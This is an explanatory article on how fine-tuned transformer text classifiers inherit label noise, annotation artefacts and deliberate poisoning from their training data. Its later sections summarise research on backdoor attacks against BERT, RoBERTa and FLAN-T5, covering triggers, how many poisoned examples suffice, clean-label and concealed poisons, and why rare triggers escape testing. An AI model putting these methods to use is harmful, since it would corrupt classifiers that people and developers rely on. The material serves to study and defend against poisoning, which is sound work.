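# Transformer text classifiers and the faults they inherit from their training data

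## How does a pretrained transformer become a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Mail services use classifiers to filter spam, websites use them to find abusive comments, and companies use them to sort customer messages by topic. Older classifiers mostly counted words. Since about 2018, developers have usually taken a transformer (a kind of neural network) that was already trained on a large body of ordinary text, and trained it a little further on examples that people have labelled for the task. This further training, called fine-tuning, works with surprisingly few examples, but the model also learns any pattern in them that goes along with the label, including patterns that got into the data by accident or that somebody planted there.

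*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google, described the standard procedure, which is to fine-tune a pretrained transformer, in this case one also called BERT. Developers have since replaced most of the model's parts, but they still fine-tune in much the same way.

### From a review to a label

Take a short film review: "A slow start, but the ending is wonderful." The task is to label it positive or negative.

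A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. A common word like "ending" is one token, but BERT's vocabulary splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". The program also puts a special classification token, which doesn't stand for any word, in front of the first word.

Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models). To build it, the model looks up one list for the token and another for its position in the text, then adds them together. When the input is a pair of texts, it also adds a list that marks which text the token belongs to. At this stage, the embedding of "slow" differs between reviews only if its position differs.

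The attention layers make each token's vector depend on the rest of the text. For every token, a layer computes how much weight to give to each token in the text, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and passes the result through a small network. BERT-base stacks 12 such layers and BERT-large 24. Attention runs in both directions, so the vector for "slow" can include information from a "but" that comes after it. How much this helps depends on the task. When Devlin and colleagues limited attention to earlier tokens, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.5% at recognising paraphrases, but only from 92.6% to 92.1% on sentences from film reviews.

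After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the vector at the classification token, called the summary vector, h. The classification head is a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each label, and multiplying W by h gives one raw score, or logit, per label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the review gets logits of 1.5 for "positive" and −0.5 for "negative", the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the program returns "positive". With two labels, the head adds 1,536 weights to the network's 110 million.

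### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining sets nearly all of these weights. BERT was pretrained on the text of English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. The training procedure selected 15% of the tokens at random, and the network learned to predict them from the surrounding words. The procedure replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a mask, but it swapped 10% for a random word and left 10% unchanged because the texts given to the finished model contain no masks. The network also learned to predict whether two passages were adjacent in the source. Neither task needs human labels, because the text contains the answers. BERT-base went through the corpus about 40 times, which took four days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

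A network must use grammar, topic and tone to fill the gap in "the ending is ___ and I left the cinema smiling". Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors, and the later layers come to encode what a passage is about and how it is phrased. Pretraining does not supply a usable summary vector, however. Devlin and colleagues note that the vector at the classification token does not meaningfully represent the sentence until the model is fine-tuned.

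### The fine-tuning step

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and a head W filled with small random numbers. For each labelled example, the model computes h, then the probabilities p = softmax(Wh). The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gave to the correct label y. The loss is zero when p(y) is 1 and grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. The training program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight in the head, the attention layers and the rest of the model, including the embeddings, a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

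The settings that Devlin and colleagues found to work across tasks are still typical:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate (scales the size of each step) | 0.00002, 0.00003 or 0.00005 |
| Batch size (examples averaged in one step) | 16 or 32 |
| Epochs (passes through the training set) | 2, 3 or 4 |

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST-2, is a standard set of about 67,000 labelled phrases and sentences from film reviews. Fine-tuning on it for three epochs at a batch size of 32 takes about 6,300 steps. Every fine-tuning result in the BERT paper took an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU. Results depended more on the settings with small datasets than with large ones. BERT-large also sometimes failed to train properly on small datasets, so its developers restarted it several times and kept the run that did best on held-out data.

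Changing all the weights means storing a full copy of the model for each task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less storage. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. A 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 12,288 between them. B starts at zero, so the layer initially computes with W₀ alone, and the gradient steps change only A, B and the head. Adding BA into W₀ after training lets the model run at its original speed. On RoBERTa-base, a model with BERT's design and a better pretraining procedure, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million weights instead of 125 million and reached 95.1% on SST-2, against 94.8% for full fine-tuning.

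### One step, with numbers

With two labels, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the head needs only a single row of weights w. It produces one logit, z = w·h, and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −4 gives 1.8%.

Suppose the half-trained model gives our review a logit of −4, which means a probability p = 0.018 of "positive", and the training set labels it "positive". The loss is −ln 0.018, or 4.02. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − y, where y is 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so here it is 0.018 − 1 = −0.982. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the summary vector has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 1), and the weights are w = (−1.5, 0.5, −0.5), which gives the logit of −4. With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves by 0.1 × 0.982 times the matching entry of h. The new weights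 are (−1.304, 0.402, −0.402), the new logit is −3.41, and the probability of "positive" rises from 1.8% to 3.2%.

The logit has moved by 0.59, although the change looks small, and eight such steps on the same example take it just past zero, where the label flips. The steps shrink as the error shrinks. If the logit had started at +4, the same step would have added only 0.01. An example moves the logit about as far as a single example can when it contradicts a confident answer, and hardly at all when the model is already confident and right.

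In a real model, h has 768 entries, the learning rate is thousands of times smaller, and each step uses the average gradient over 16 or 32 examples. The usual optimiser, Adam, also rescales each weight's step. However, all 110 million weights change at once, so h changes as well as w, but the factor p − y is the same.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the logit is exactly zero and the model is undecided. The boundary is flat in the space of summary vectors, where it is defined by w·h = 0, but it has no simple shape among texts, because the layers underneath can send two nearly identical sentences to opposite sides. A gradient step on one review moves the boundary and changes the logits of other texts too. In the toy example, the logit of a text with summary vector h′ changes by 0.0982 × (h·h′), so texts with vectors similar to the review's shift in the same direction as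 the review, whatever the reason for the similarity.

### Why a few thousand labels are enough

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus has about 3,500 training pairs. BERT-large achieved an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 89.3 on it, compared with 86.0 for the best system before pretrained transformers. On a task with just 2,500 examples, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.1%.

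Fine-tuning needs few examples partly because only the head, with a thousand or two weights, has to be learned from scratch. The rest of the network only needs adjusting. In one test, Devlin and colleagues froze BERT-base, fed its vectors to a small separate network that had to find names in text, and came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning (96.1 against 96.4). Most of what that task required was already in the pretrained vectors. The adjustment itself also seems to require little learning. Earlier work found that a pretrained model still learns well when its weights can change only within a small random subspace, and Hu and colleagues showed with LoRA that a change of very low rank is often enough. Because training has few directions to search, it needs few examples to choose among them.

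The number of labels needed depends on the task. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, increased the training set on eight datasets to find where fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa overtook large language models given only instructions. This took 40 labels for sorting news into four topics, 350 for SST-2, and 4,250 for yes-or-no questions about a passage. When the large model's prompt also included worked examples, the figure for SST-2 rose to 9,000. These are averages over many runs, and results vary widely with small training sets. To do better on SST-2 even in a poor run, the small model needed 900 labels against a large model given only instructions and 20,000 against one also given examples.

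Other studies give figures of the same order. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that using ten labelled examples per category beat GPT-4 given no examples by more than 5% on two tasks with many categories, but did not help with sentiment. This fits the pattern Pecher and colleagues found, since a task with two or three categories would have only 20 to 30 examples in total. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024), RoBERTa-large performed below its potential with fewer than about 200 examples.

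Fine-tuning can teach the model unintended patterns just as efficiently. Cross-entropy compares the model's probability with the label, regardless of why the label is right. Suppose that, in three thousand reviews, a certain actor's name happens to occur almost only in positive ones. The pretrained network can already represent that name, so a small adjustment is enough to tie it to the positive label. This lowers the loss, just as getting better at recognizing praise would.

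A fine-tuned classifier is very good at finding regularities in its examples, but it has much less to go on when the answer lies outside them. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence of this. The paper compares fine-tuned BERT with a prompted language model about seventy times its size. BERT did better at detecting hate speech in Chinese texts where the dataset's makers had disguised words by replacing them with others that sound the same, getting 82.8% right against 68.6%. The prompted model did better at telling false statements from true ones, with 85.7% against BERT's 65.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the word substitutions follow patterns a model can learn from the examples, whereas no training set of that size covers enough facts to teach a model what is true. Their explanation is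 consistent with how fine-tuning works, but their evidence for it, a look at how well the internal vectors separate the classes, is suggestive rather than conclusive.

### What people use in 2025 and 2026

BERT is still widely used. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025 alone. BERT's best-known successor is ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024) because so many working systems still ran on the original. Like BERT, it is an encoder, a transformer that reads in both directions and produces vectors rather than text. It has versions with 149 and 395 million parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. On SST-2, *Seq vs Seq* reports scores of 93.1% for BERT-base and 96.0% for ModernBERT-base.

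Others have built on ModernBERT. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish encoder, calls ModernBERT's design the de facto basis for single-language models and mentions mmBERT, which extends the design to more than 1,800 languages. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) returns to a different pretraining task, in which the network identifies tokens that have been replaced.

Builders can also fine-tune a large language model, often by training low-rank adapters instead of the full weights. Most such models are decoders, which read from left to right, so the natural summary vector is the one at the last token. Alternatively, builders train the model to write the label as a word. Pecher and colleagues tuned three language models this way and found that ten labelled examples brought them close to the accuracy they reached with the full dataset. Encoders still classify better than decoders of the same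 size, though. Weller and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same data with the same recipe, and their 400-million-parameter encoder beat a one-billion-parameter decoder at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after they had retrained the decoder to read in both directions.

An obvious alternative to fine-tuning a classifier is to prompt a large model. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets. The costs are in US dollars per million texts and range from the least to the most expensive model or prompt in each group.

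| Dataset | Best fine-tuned encoder (F1) | Best prompted model (F1) | Encoder cost | Prompting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 94.8 | 96.5 | 12–33 | 843–2,120 |
| SST-2 (short phrases from reviews) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 5–8 | 192–600 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 94.6 | 91.4 | 6–10 | 276–1,272 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 99.4 | 98.8 | 7–11 | 463–2,702 |

The difference in cost is too large to be an artefact of the set-up. The accuracy figures need more caution, because the encoders had between 25,000 and 560,000 training examples, which few real projects have, and both prompted models have since had successors. The SST-2 result may also overstate the encoders' accuracy. The sizes of its training, validation and test sets add up to that of the original training set, which suggests that Valdes Gonzalez split that set again. It contains many fragments of the same sentences,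 so a random split would put fragments of some sentences in both the training and test sets. On full film reviews, the prompted models were more accurate than the encoders. The results indicate that, with a fixed set of labels and plenty of examples, a small fine-tuned model is about as accurate as prompting and costs around a hundredth as much.

Some systems combine a small fine-tuned classifier with a large language model. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa model sorts survey answers by topic and passes an answer to GPT-3.5 only when its confidence is below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of sending every answer to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the arrangement does not depend on which large model is used.

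These classifiers are inexpensive to run, so they are used where there is too much text for more expensive methods. Familiar examples are spam filtering and moderation. Warner and colleagues also mention encoders that block toxic prompts before they reach a chat system. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned as a classifier, checks both users' messages and the chat model's answers.

A less visible use of text classifiers is filtering training data. *moBERTo* (2026) describes a Portuguese version of ModernBERT. Two trained classifiers, one for educational value and one for science and technology, selected its training pages from a huge web crawl. If such a filter has learned a wrong pattern, some documents will be missing from the next model's training data and others will be overrepresented.

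## Which faults in the data does a fine-tuned classifier pick up?

The IMDB dataset contains 50,000 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". Half are for training and half are for testing. Training data like these can have four kinds of faults.

| Fault | What it might look like in film reviews | Does it go with a feature of the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | A tired annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button | No |
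| Systematic label errors | A labelling program counts negative words, so it marks every review containing "not bad" as negative | Yes |
| Annotation artefact | The labels are right, but one actor happens to appear almost only in positive reviews | Yes |
| Deliberate poisoning | Somebody adds reviews that tie a chosen phrase to one label | Usually |

The last column matters more than the number of bad examples. If 500 of the 25,000 training reviews (2%) have wrong labels, scattered at random, then 98% of clearly positive reviews still have the label "positive". If the model gives every clearly positive review the same probability p of being positive, its average loss on them is −0.98 ln p − 0.02 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.98. The model becomes slightly less confident but still gives the right answer, even on the reviews with wrong labels.

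Now suppose the error rate is still 2%, but the 500 wrong labels all belong to positive reviews that contain "not bad". None of these reviews is labelled "positive", so the loss keeps falling as p approaches zero. The model can detect the phrase, and it learns to treat "not bad" as a sign of a negative review.

### Random label errors

Researchers usually study random errors by flipping labels in a dataset whose labels are mostly correct. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, did this with IMDB and fine-tuned BERT on the altered data. They trained some models until the training loss stopped falling, and stopped others early, when accuracy peaked on a held-out set with the same share of wrong labels. They left the test labels unchanged.

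| Training labels flipped | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| 45% | 80.1% | 59.0% |

With early stopping, flipping a fifth of the labels lowers accuracy by less than two points. At 40%, the calculation above gives p = 0.6 for a clearly positive review. The prediction is still correct, but 0.6 is close enough to 0.5 that a chance surplus of wrong labels among similar reviews can reverse it. The results at 40% and 45% also varied by several points between runs. Random errors do less harm when there are more classes, because they are spread over several wrong answers. On AG News, which has four topics, accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 85.5% when 70% of the labels were wrong.

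The second column of accuracies is much worse because a network with 110 million weights can eventually memorise the label of each review. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, describe three phases in this process as BERT learns to find names in news text. In the first, accuracy rises quickly on both the training data and held-out text as the model learns patterns that many examples share. In the second, which can last several epochs, hardly anything changes and the model's answers contradict the wrong labels in its training set. In the third, the model memorises those labels and gets worse on new text. With 30% of the labels wrong, stopping training in the second phase kept the loss of performance to 0.9%.

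The middle phase seems to come from pretraining. Tänzer and colleagues didn't find it when they trained the same network from random weights, and a pretrained image model began memorising wrong labels at once. In studies of other tasks, models also learned the right answers before the wrong ones. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), a small probe trained on the model's internal vectors could recover the original label of a mislabelled SST-2 sentence before the wrong one. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that language models trained partly on sums with wrong answers first gave the correct answers, which they had never been shown, and later learned the wrong ones.

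### Systematic label errors

People and programs rarely mislabel text at random. Zhu and colleagues also tested BERT on news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá that a set of rules had labelled by topic. One rule labelled a headline "Africa" if it named an African country or capital. The rules mislabelled 50% of the Hausa training headlines and 33% of the Yorùbá ones. Training on these labels instead of correct ones lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 47.0% in Hausa and from 74.5% to 64.7% in Yorùbá.

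Early stopping made no difference in Hausa, where both training methods ended at 47.0%, but it had added more than 20 points on IMDB with 40% of the labels flipped. The difference may depend on how quickly the model fits the wrong labels. With random flips, the wrongly labelled examples still had clearly higher losses than the rest when training stopped, so the model had not yet fitted them. With rule-based labels, the losses of the two groups overlapped much more. A rule based on country names produces errors that correlate with those names, and BERT can learn that pattern as quickly as it learns the topics.

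This comparison has two weaknesses. The Hausa training set has about 2,000 headlines, against 21,000 reviews in the IMDB experiment, so some of the damage may come from the small training set. Also, wrong labels outnumber right ones for the topic "Nigeria", so a model that follows its labels will fail there even if the errors have no pattern. *NoiseBench* (2024) offers a closer comparison on the task of finding names. Models in its tests memorised real errors from crowd workers, rules and language models immediately, but memorised simulated errors only after a delay.

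Realistic errors are not always more harmful, however. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) replaced correct labels with ones that human annotators had given when they disagreed. At an error rate of 30%, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.0% on SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, and from 91.0% to 73.0% on a set of tweets labelled word by word for part of speech. Agro and Aldarmaki suspect that many of the SNLI pairs are ambiguous, so that the "wrong" label is often defensible. If so, the model would learn little that is consistently false from the errors. SNLI also has about thirty times as many training examples as the tweet dataset, which makes the two results hard to compare.

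Ordinary datasets contain fewer errors than these experiments used. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for examples where a trained model confidently predicted a different label from the one given, then showed each example to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. By this measure, 725 (2.9%) of the 25,000 IMDB test labels are wrong. The rate was 1.1% for a collection of newsgroup posts and an estimated 3.9% for Amazon reviews. These rates are lower limits, because nobody checked the labels that matched the model's predictions.

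Of the 725 reviews that make up the 2.9% for IMDB, a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173, about 0.7% of the test set. The workers reached no majority on the other 552, which are probably mixed or unclear reviews rather than plain mistakes.

Northcutt and colleagues say that the errors across their ten datasets are mainly systematic. Their best evidence comes from mislabeled test images, where larger models predicted the dataset's wrong label more often than smaller models did, and the correct label less often. A larger model could not learn to predict purely random mistakes. I would not rely on this claim for IMDB, where most of the disputed labels are unclear cases.

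Harder tasks have higher rates of labelling errors. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets about whether one text is factually consistent with another. Four language models labelled the examples, and two of the researchers re-examined every case where the models' joint answer differed from the original label. They found errors in 6.2% of a paraphrase dataset, 8.1% of a fact-checking dataset, 16.9% of a set of summaries and 21.2% of a set of dialogue replies. The samples are small, and the reviewers were testing a method they had proposed themselves, though they judged without seeing the original labels. The lowest plausible rate for the dialogue data is still 15.8%.

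Some systematic errors come from the annotation instructions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) examined two published codebooks, the written rules that tell annotators which label to use. Both had incomplete or conflicting rules, and language models following them made errors that became less common on new texts after targeted revisions to the codebooks. Some of the problem categories were the same for two language models. Hiring more careful annotators would not fix such errors, because an annotator who carefully follows a bad rule makes the same mistake every time.

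### Annotation artefacts

Training data can contain an artefact even when every label is correct. Some film reviewers write their score in the review, and a model can learn to rely on "8/10" instead of the rest of the text. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) mentions such ratings as a pattern that earlier researchers had found. Relying on scores does little harm as long as new reviews also include them, but it doesn't help the model classify reviews without them.

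The best-known artefacts come from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she is not taking money for any of her sticks. For the hypothesis that might or might not be true, the worker added a purpose, writing that she is selling them to help provide for her family. Many workers used these shortcuts.

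The paper then reports results for a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and word pairs. It performed well even though the task, as defined, can't be done without the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists some of the clues that researchers have found. In SNLI, "nobody" and "no" are associated with the contradiction label, while general words such as "outdoors" and "animal" are associated with entailment, the label for a hypothesis that follows from the premise. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, "did not" is associated with false claims.

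Test examples usually come from the same workers as the training examples, so a model that relies on the clues gets a high test score. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set, HANS, in which three such shortcuts often give the wrong answer:

- **Word overlap.** The model assumes that a hypothesis follows if all its words are in the premise. "The critic was praised by the director" would then imply "The critic praised the director".
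- **Subsequence.** It assumes that any unbroken run of words from the premise is true. "The critic near the director slept" would imply "The director slept".
- **Constituent.** It assumes that any complete grammatical part of the premise is true. "If the critic slept, the director left" would imply "The critic slept".

BERT and the other models tested did very poorly on HANS after training on MNLI, another inference dataset. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), BERT got about 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs right but only about 52% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa, which has better pretraining, reached 74.5% on HANS.

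A classifier may not use every correlation in its training data, so Ravuru and Srivastava tested which ones BERT and RoBERTa use. They had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI, kept ten that reliably occurred with a particular label, and had another model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped, it had been relying on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten. The rewriting can change other things in the examples, so the measured effects are upper limits.

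Better pretraining did not help with every artefact. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa both relied on ten patterns, six of which involve words for groups such as religions or ethnicities. BERT was right on 92.6% of comments overall but on only 59.0% in its worst combination of group and label. RoBERTa, which had been more robust on HANS, was right on 55.7% in its worst. A moderation system with this fault may remove harmless comments because they mention a particular group.

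In sentiment classification, Ravuru and Srivastava found no sign that BERT relied on artefacts. They tested eight word patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2, and removing them barely changed BERT's answers. However, the words that correlated with the labels were mostly words of praise or complaint, which are part of the task. The result therefore provides little evidence about patterns unrelated to sentiment, and it comes from a single training run.

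Eshuijs and colleagues created such a pattern in IMDB themselves. They cut the reviews down to two sentences and, in a small share of the training set, replaced an actor's name. One actor, whom they called "good", appeared only in positive reviews and a "bad" one only in negative reviews. The labels stayed as they were. Then they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and swapped names in the test reviews. With the planted names in 0.3% of the training set, about 72 reviews, the accuracies were:

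| Test reviews | Original name | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When each name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. It also picked up an imperfect link between name and label. When each name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and a fifth of those had the other label, accuracy on misleading reviews fell by four points.

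BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2018 or 2019, so the results don't establish how strongly newer encoders or large fine-tuned language models rely on artefacts. The artefacts persist, however. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again trained a model on SNLI hypotheses alone, and its confidence averaged 84% on contradictions marked by words like "not" and "nobody". Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove them. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict labels from the hypotheses alone when language models had written them. A classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that hypotheses written by different models have some patterns in common.

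### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker who can add or change training examples may want to make the classifier worse at everything. Flipping labels at random is an inefficient way to do this, as the IMDB figures show, but an attacker can choose more damaging examples. The attacker may instead want the model to mislabel one particular text, such as a single spam email, and otherwise behave as before.

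In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to give a planted answer whenever a certain feature, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or something less obvious, such as a style of writing, and the attacker can then use it in any number of new texts. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) state that a successful backdoor must change the model's answers when the trigger is present and leave performance on ordinary inputs about the same.

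Researchers check these conditions with two measurements. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that wrongly receive the planted label. Researchers also report the number of poisoned examples (the poison count) and their share of the training set (the poison rate).

The actor experiment was designed to study artefacts, but it can also serve as an example. The "bad" actor's name acts as the trigger, and "negative" is the planted label. The poison rate is 0.3%, and clean accuracy is 77%, averaged over positive and negative reviews with their original names. The attack success rate is 45.7%, the share of positive reviews containing the trigger that the model labels negative. An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless we know the error rate on the same texts without the trigger. With the original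 names, the model labels 15.9% of these reviews negative, so the trigger accounts for about 30 points.

The labels in that experiment were all correct, because the "bad" actor's name was added only to negative reviews. This is called clean-label poisoning. In label-flipped poisoning, the poisoned examples have wrong labels. For instance, an enthusiastic review containing the trigger might be labelled "negative". An audit like that of Northcutt and colleagues might find flipped labels, but clean-label poisoning leaves no wrong labels to find, even if a person checks every example.

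### How a backdoor differs from an artefact

Fine-tuning works the same way on a backdoor and an artefact. The training program receives texts and labels, but no information about who wrote them or why. Ravuru and Srivastava define an artefact in terms of probabilities. A feature a goes with a label y if P(y | a), the share of examples with that feature that have the label, differs from P(y), the label's share of the whole dataset. For the "bad" actor, P(negative | actor) is 1 and P(negative) is 0.5. These probabilities, the loss and its gradient would be the same whether the actor had made several terrible films, a researcher had planted the name, or a rival had planted it out of spite.

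Khaddaj and colleagues make the general argument with images. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the resulting model tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Hats occur naturally in photographs, so a program searching for planted patterns has no basis for singling them out unless it makes assumptions about the data or the attack. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture often makes a model trained on the standard ImageNet collection label it "tennis ball", although nobody had planted that trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in image models trained on data that nobody had tampered with.

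For text, *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) builds a defence on the same idea and credits Manoj and Blum with briefly mentioning it in 2021. Two years later, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still counted only a few studies that treat backdoors this way, and suggested that methods against artefacts might work on backdoors and vice versa.

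Neural networks can learn a pattern even when it is rare. This matters for the comparison because word overlap is common throughout MNLI, whereas a planted phrase may occur in only a few dozen examples out of tens of thousands. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. With one to three such images, the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than ten percentage points on a noticeably larger share of test images. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The effect is weaker than a successful backdoor, since a ten-point rise often won't change the predicted class, and it was clearest for a pattern of strong random noise covering the whole image.

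In text, Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed at least 25 sentences with place names before it labelled any place names, and about 100 to do it well. This looks like the opposite result, but I think the two are compatible. Place names vary, so the model has to learn what they have in common, while a trigger can be the same words every time. In the actor experiment, a name in 0.1% of the training set, or about 25 reviews, had a clear effect. Rarity alone doesn't prevent the model from learning a backdoor, though how many examples it needs is a separate question.

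The objection is stronger for testing. People can look for common artefacts. Simple counts show that "nobody" goes with contradiction, and McCoy and colleagues could work out from the nature of the task which shortcuts to test. A rare trigger is probably absent from the test set, so clean accuracy stays normal, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase has no particular reason to try it. The person who planted it can use it at any time. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that several defences rely on assumptions about what poisoned examples look like, and that an attacker who knows these assumptions can choose examples that violate them.

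## How many poisoned examples does it take?

Fifty poisoned examples among 67,000 clean ones can be enough to control how a classifier labels sentences containing a chosen phrase. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the 67,439 training examples of SST-2 plus between 1 and 50 poisoned ones. They wanted the model to label negative sentences as positive whenever the phrase appeared. They tried three phrases: a film title ("James Bond: No Time to Die"), the name of a research conference, and "this talentless actor", which should be hard to associate with praise.

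The test for each phrase used 100 negative sentences from the validation set, with the phrase in place of the main noun. For example, "This movie is boring" became "James Bond: No Time to Die is boring". With 50 mislabelled examples that contained the phrase, the attack success rate was 100% for all three phrases. The poison rate was only 0.07%, and accuracy on ordinary validation sentences fell by at most a tenth of a point, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

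Wallace and colleagues also made poisoned examples that had no words in common with the phrase, so someone who searched the training set for the phrase would find none of them. Fifty of these examples gave a success rate of 49% for the film title, and the rate varied between the three phrases. With 100 test sentences, the margin of error on that 49% is about ten percentage points either way. This doesn't include variation between training runs, which may be larger.

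The same attack was harder to carry out on models that write text. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 online comments and tried to make it write negative sentences about a brand of phone. It began to do so only with at least 50 poisoned examples that named the phone. With 150 examples that didn't name it, nearly 20% of the generated texts were negative. Counts measured on text generators, which supply much of the later evidence, may therefore be too high for classifiers.

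### Wrong labels and correct labels

The 50 examples that gave 100% success were plainly mislabelled, so a careful reader could have caught them. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) measured how many more are needed when every label is correct. They fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs (MNLI) and emails (the Enron spam dataset), using a rare string of letters as the trigger. They added poisoned examples until the model gave the planted label to nearly every text with the trigger.

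Fewer than 300 label-flipped examples were enough for the attack to succeed on each dataset. With similar numbers of clean-label examples, the success rate stayed below 60%. Near-perfect success took almost 3,000 clean-label examples on SST-2, about ten times as many as with flipped labels, and 1,500 on MNLI. A positive review already contains evidence for the label "positive", so the model learns to rely less on the trigger.

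On the Enron emails, the clean-label attack needed more than 10,000 examples, and the model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 52.5%. Gupta and Krishna attribute the drop to label imbalance, since every added email was labelled "not spam". A drop this large rules the attack out as a successful backdoor, because anyone who tested the spam filter would discard it.

The figure of 3,000 isn't a minimum either. Gupta and Krishna also tested a more efficient clean-label attack, which needed as little as a fifth of the examples.

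Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, found a similar gap with a different kind of model, FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter language model that answers "positive" or "negative" in words. Twenty label-flipped examples in a mixture of film and business reviews gave 100% success on four sets of test reviews. An unpoisoned model made the same mistake on 5% to 16% of them. Clean-label poisoning of SST-2 took far more examples. The success rate was 99.2% with 181 examples, and the researchers generally needed to poison 4% to 5% of the positive reviews for moderate to high success.

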